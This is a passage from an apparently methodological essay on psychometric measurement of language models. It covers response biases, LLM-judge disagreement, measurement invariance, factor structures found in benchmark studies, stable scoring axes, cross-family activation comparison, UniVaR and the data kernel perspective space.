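A habit of giving higher answers to every item doesn't shift a scale's score if half the items are reverse-scored. Contreras's Boldness and Deference scales have no such balance, so a habit that adds 0.4 to every answer would raise a model's Boldness by 0.4 and lower its Deference by 0.4 without any change in behavior. Meyer and colleagues found that the share of items on which the trait and the bias move the answer in opposite directions almost entirely predicts how reliable a test appears. When all the items are scored in the same direction, the habit alone is enough to make the answers consistent.

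Reverse-scored items don't remove a bias toward socially desirable answers. Contreras cites research in which models' self-descriptions shifted in that direction by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they answered more items. The shift was larger in more capable models, so a questionnaire could show a gap between a strong model and a weak one even if they behave alike.

Sometimes even the pattern of which items group together differs. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared people's answers to a Big Five inventory with the answers of models imitating those people. With Gemma 4 31B, the items generally grouped as they do in people. With Qwen 3.5 Plus, given only a person's demographics, the items grouped that way only after several were removed, including all four reverse-scored agreeableness items. A tendency to agree with items regardless of their content could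 explain this, and could also explain the factor of reverse-scored items that Peereboom and colleagues found.

Using an LLM judge instead of a questionnaire avoids the tested model's response habits but introduces the judge's own. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models score transcripts of companies' earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and uncertainty. The rank correlation between two models' scores averaged only 0.52. Averaging several judges' scores made the rankings more stable for most measures, but how high the scores were still depended on which judges were included.

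This matters for Contreras's ratings because no judge rated models from its own developer. Suppose one of the three judges scores every reply 0.6 points higher than the other two. The judge would raise most models' average ratings by 0.2 points, but not those of its own developer's models. Those models would look 0.2 points lower than they should unless the researcher first adjusts for each judge's average.

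Some researchers consider strict invariance too demanding. *GYROval* points out that Christian Welzel, who created a widely used survey index of "emancipative values", rejects the requirement, and that his index doesn't meet it across countries. How much invariance a study needs depends on its purpose. Equal loadings are enough to study whether each company's more cautious models make fewer mistakes. Finding out which company's models are more cautious also requires equal intercepts.

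### Too few models, and too many relatives

To test invariance, a researcher fits the factor model to each group separately, then forces the loadings and intercepts to be equal across groups and checks whether the fit gets much worse. This requires many members in each group, but a single AI model contributes only one row to a table of models, so it has no loadings of its own. Repeated runs or personas would supply more rows, but those rows vary for different reasons than AI models do.

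Splitting Contreras's 25 models into two groups would leave about 12 in each. In groups that small, two features could correlate at 0.8 in one group and 0.4 in the other without the difference being statistically significant. Finding no significant difference in loadings would therefore be weak evidence that the loadings are equal.

Related models make the problem worse. If n models come in families of k, and relatives' scores correlate at ρ, the sample is worth roughly

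n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent models when the goal is to estimate an average. Thirty models in families of five, with a correlation of 0.6 between relatives, are worth about nine. Estimates of loadings don't follow this formula exactly, but they suffer in the same way.

### One factor, three or eight

Studies of benchmark scores show how much the choice of models and tests can affect the factors found. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of tests. They found three factors that accounted for 82 percent of the variance, and named them comprehension, language modeling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning. The fit was poor (CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26), as they expected with so few models. Twenty-one of the 29 models came from three companies: OpenAI, Cohere and AI21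 Labs.

The language modeling factor may depend on the mix of models. Eight of the 29 models were instruction-tuned, and they tended to score lower on language modeling (correlation of −0.50) but higher on reasoning (0.44). In a sample of only instruction-tuned models, this difference would disappear, and the two factors might be harder to tell apart or correlate more strongly.

*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) found a single factor that accounted for 85 percent of the variance among 1,232 models from a public leaderboard. The models ranged from 1 million to 180 billion parameters, and Ilić didn't filter out related ones. About half of 25 randomly selected models were further-trained versions of Meta's Llama models. Pooling very weak and very strong models strengthens a general factor, just as pooling liked and disliked acquaintances strengthened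 Agreeableness in Peabody and Goldberg's data.

The tests were also alike, since nearly all came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. Parallel analysis suggested a second factor, whose main test was TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common misconceptions. Ilić dropped this factor because it correlated 0.8 with the first and its tests had no clear theoretical connection. This was reasonable for a study of ability, but someone looking for behavioral dimensions would be interested in a test that the general factor explains poorly.

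In a later study, Ilić and Gilles Gignac analyzed 591 language models' results on 12 tests, expecting to find four abilities from a theory of human intelligence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that they assigned tests to these abilities using the tests' descriptions. The four-ability model produced negative variances, which are impossible. A model with a general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading fit much better. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one factor, across 156 language models.

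By contrast, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *IQ Test for LLMs*, found eight factors, including long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. They tested 60 instruction-tuned models on 44 tasks and kept enough factors to cover 85 percent of the variance.

| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 82% |
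| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | 1 | 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 narrower | 66% (general factor) |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | about 85% |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose two math tests correlate 0.8, two reading tests correlate 0.8, and every math test correlates 0.5 with every reading test. The eigenvalues are 2.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. A researcher who keeps only components with eigenvalues above 1 will report a general ability that explains 70 percent of the variance. If the researcher instead keeps two components and applies varimax, the result will be a math ability and a reading ability, each explaining 45 percent, and no general ability. Maimon and colleagues assumed uncorrelated factors, and Ilić points out that rotations of this kind rule out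 a general factor.

Maimon and colleagues also tested whether their factors depended on particular models. They removed a random 30 percent of the models five times, and each factor stayed within 14 degrees of its original direction. This is encouraging, but the 60 models come from 24 families, and random removal usually leaves other models from the same family in the sample. It is worth removing whole families too, because Contreras's Verbosity factor changed a good deal when OpenAI's models were left out.

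### How new models change old scores

The population of models also changes quickly. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tracked the general factor over time. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 percent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 percent among four models released from September 2024 on. Krakauer links the drop to the arrival of models trained to reason at length. Four models are too few to show this, because even random scores for four models would typically put more than half of the variance on the first component.

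The effect of release date is clearer. When Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's trend over time, using five benchmarks and 19 models, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent. Some of the general factor therefore reflects newer models doing better across the benchmarks. Release date can affect behavioral axes too. Newer models scored lower on Zhao and colleagues' Responsible factor, so some of its features may correlate only because they became less common over the same period.

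Adding models to a study can change an existing model's score in two ways, the first of which is by shifting the average. Suppose a model hedges in 30 percent of its replies, and the models in the study average 20 percent with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so its hedging score is +1. If new releases raise the average to 35 percent and the standard deviation stays the same, its score falls to −0.5, although it hedges as often as before.

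Adding new models can also rotate the axis. Krakauer added models in order of release and measured how far the first component rotated at each step. With four benchmarks, it never moved more than 0.57 degrees. With a fifth, a test of graduate-level science questions, adding DeepSeek V3 rotated it by 6.4 degrees. Krakauer treats this as a notable change, but the first component is so dominant that the old and new scores would correlate above 0.99.

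Axes with similar eigenvalues are much less stable. In the earlier example, a model that scored 1 on caution and 0 on warmth would score 0.71 on both new axes after the 45-degree turn. Most behavioral axes are more like these than like the general factor, because none has a much larger eigenvalue than the others.

A researcher can prevent both changes by fixing the axis. This means storing the original averages, standard deviations and weights and using them for every new model. Maimon and colleagues calculate a new model's scores as

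θ = ΛᵀR⁻¹z

where z contains the model's results, standardized with the original averages and standard deviations, R is the original correlation matrix and Λ the original loadings. Old scores then never change, and a new model's score doesn't depend on which other models came out that year.

However, fixed axes can't represent a new kind of difference. If a new model hedges far more than the old ones but gives far fewer warnings, the two can cancel out and give it an average caution score. The researcher should also check how well the axes reproduce each new model's results. When Maimon and colleagues did this for 20 models, holding out one at a time, only bloomz-1b7 had an unusually large error. If many new models had such errors, the researcher would need to extract new axes.

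Fixing the weights doesn't help if the instrument changes, for example when a company retires the model that served as judge. In that case, researchers can use anchor items, which stay the same across versions. For example, they could have the new judge rate stored replies from the old study. If it rates them 0.4 points higher on average than the old judge did, they can subtract 0.4 from its other ratings, provided the gap is similar for different kinds of replies.

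Anchor items can also link groups of models, but only if the items work the same way in every group, which can't be established from the scores alone. If each item's intercept is higher in one group by λc, where λ is the item's loading, the answers look the same as if the models in that group had c more of the trait. A model that agrees too readily with every statement, including the anchors, therefore looks the same as one with more of the trait. Telling them apart requires reverse-scored items or evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as how often each model refuses requests.

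### A common space for activations

Comparing activations poses a more basic problem, because models have different numbers of them, in no common order. A researcher can't look up which direction in Qwen corresponds to a given direction in Llama. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing how the same roles were arranged in each model. Kim and Han (2026) do something similar in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, using 300 prompts from HELM, which they call anchors.

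They run all 300 prompts through a model and record the activations aᵢ at the last token of each prompt. They subtract the average μ of these activations and scale each result to length 1:

âᵢ = (aᵢ − μ) / |aᵢ − μ|

A direction v in that model then gets 300 coordinates, one for each prompt:

cᵢ = âᵢ · v / |v|

Each coordinate is the cosine between the direction and one prompt's centered activations. With 300 prompts, models of different sizes both get 300 coordinates, so a researcher can compare them. If there were only three prompts, a refusal direction might have the coordinates (0.6, −0.2, 0.1) in one model and (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) in another. The cosine similarity between these two sets of coordinates is 0.96, so the direction relates to the prompts in much the same way in both models.

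Kim and Han applied this to ten axes in one model from each of the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families. The same axis had an average similarity of 0.79 between models in the first four families, but only 0.19 between Gemma and the others. The 0.79 is somewhat inflated, because for each model they used the layer that gave the highest similarity between families.

The ten axes were chosen in advance from contrasts between benchmarks, so the method compares axes but doesn't discover them. Some of the contrasts mix several differences. The toxicity axis, for instance, is the difference between toxic online comments and news articles, so it may partly separate comments from news. All the activations come from models reading prompts, so the refusal axis reflects how a model represents harmful requests, not necessarily how it responds to them. The steering results suggest that the axis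 also affects behavior, since adding a refusal direction built from other model families raised a model's refusal rate by up to 46 percentage points.

Gemma's results resemble a failure of scalar invariance. A classifier trained on the other four models to sort prompts into the ten categories recognized only 1 percent of Gemma's math prompts. But when the task was only to rank prompts on the math axis, a randomly chosen math prompt ranked above a randomly chosen non-math prompt 97 percent of the time. Gemma's prompts seem to be in the right order on that axis but shifted relative to the other models' prompts. A shift can't explain all of Gemma's results, because the ranking for science questions was barely better than chance (56 percent).

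The projection also can't show which model has more of a trait. It makes directions comparable across models but doesn't give them a common zero point, because Kim and Han subtract each model's own average before placing its activations in the common space. If one model represented every prompt as more threatening than another model did, this subtraction would remove the difference.

### UniVaR

Other methods compare models by their answers without naming any axes. Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues introduced UniVaR, which turns answers about values into embeddings, in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* (2025). They argue that surveys with 6 to 19 dimensions can't capture the full range of values in a model.

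The study began with 87 values from human research, including Schwartz's and Rokeach's. Language models wrote questions about each value, and 4,296 remained after a manual check. Fifteen models answered paraphrased versions of these questions in up to 25 languages, and a program translated everything into English. The researchers treated each of the 127 combinations of model and language as having its own values.

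They then trained a network on the answers from eight of the models. The network takes two sets of questions and answers at a time and learns to give them similar embeddings if they come from the same combination and different embeddings if they don't. Because the two sets can contain different questions, the network has to learn what a model's answers have in common.

Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested UniVaR by using it to identify which combination of model and language had produced an answer to a new question. When they compared the answer with its nearest neighbors, UniVaR identified the right combination about 20 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best ordinary embedding and 0.8 percent for guessing. The lead was smaller when they trained a simple classifier on the embeddings instead, at 19 percent against 12 percent.

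Models have characteristic ways of writing, so UniVaR could identify a model without measuring its values. In the same test with questions that don't involve values, its accuracy fell to under 3 percent, which is good evidence that it doesn't rely on general writing style. But UniVaR could still learn to recognize a model's stock way of answering sensitive questions, such as opening with a reminder that it is an AI, instead of the values behind the answer. The translations may also contain errors typical of each language, which would help UniVaR identify the language.

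### The data kernel perspective space

Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, use a more general method that needs no special training. They ask n models the same m questions and turn every answer into an embedding. If a model answers a question several times, they average the embeddings. Each model i then has a table Xᵢ with one row per question, and the distance between two models is

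Dᵢⱼ = |Xᵢ − Xⱼ| / √m

where |Xᵢ − Xⱼ| is the square root of the sum of all squared differences between the two tables. This version of the formula comes from *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (2025). The 2024 paper divides by m instead, which makes no difference to the shape of the map for a fixed set of questions. Multidimensional scaling, a method that turns a table of distances into a map, then gives each model a position in a few dimensions.

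Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues (2024) prove in *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* that, as the number of answers per question grows, distances on the estimated map approach those on a map built from the models' true average answers. This also holds as researchers add questions, as long as the average variance of the answers grows more slowly than the number of answers per question. The guarantee covers positions only up to rotation, reflection and shift, so the map's horizontal axis has no meaning of its own, just as an unrotated factor need not have any.

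The map can still predict properties of models. Helm and colleagues placed 58 models on a map, many of them further-trained or merged versions of one another, and predicted each model's toxicity from its nearest neighbor's. With enough questions, this worked better than averaging the toxicity of the model's direct relatives. The questions came from the same dataset as the toxicity scores, so the test doesn't show how well a general-purpose map would do.

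Two models can be close together on a map made from one set of questions and far apart on a map made from a different set. In another test, the team trained 50 versions of Llama 2 7B, half of them partly on questions and answers about politics, and tried to tell the two halves apart. Ten questions about politics worked about as well as 50 questions on unrelated topics.

Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, work out how many questions are needed. They write the squared difference between two models' answers to a question q as a sum over r directions:

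d²(q) = Σ αₖ(q) φₖ

Here φₖ is how much the two models differ along direction k, and αₖ(q) is how strongly question q brings out that difference. Let ρₖ be the share of questions that don't bring out direction k at all. With enough models to learn from, the probability that m random questions are not enough to classify models better than chance is at most about Σ ρₖᵐ. If there is one direction and 90 percent of questions don't bring it out, the bound is 12 percent for 20 questions and 0.5 percent for 50.

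### What distances leave out

Every model on such a map answers the same questions, and the same embedding model processes every answer, so the way a model describes itself can't distort the scale. But the embedding determines which differences count. An embedding that is sensitive to length will place a model with short answers far from one with long answers, even if they give the same advice. Averages also hide some differences. A model that refuses half the time and complies half the time could have the same average as one that always gives vague, partial help. The 2026 study allows for distances that compare all of a model's answers instead of their averages.

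A distance also doesn't show how two models differ. If a company's new model is far from its old one, the company knows that something changed, but not whether the new model is warmer, more cautious or just more likely to use tables. Two models can be equally far from a third for unrelated reasons. Someone choosing a model for a job, or a researcher trying to correct one, needs to know which behaviors differ and in which direction.

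Researchers can add names afterward by finding the direction on the map along which some measured property, such as toxicity, increases most. This works only for properties that someone has thought to measure. Helm, Ohata and Priebe's directions could suggest new properties, because a researcher can read the questions that bring out each direction and look for what they have in common. But when there is more than one direction, the researcher again has to choose a rotation (Helm et al. suggest varimax) and then name the result.
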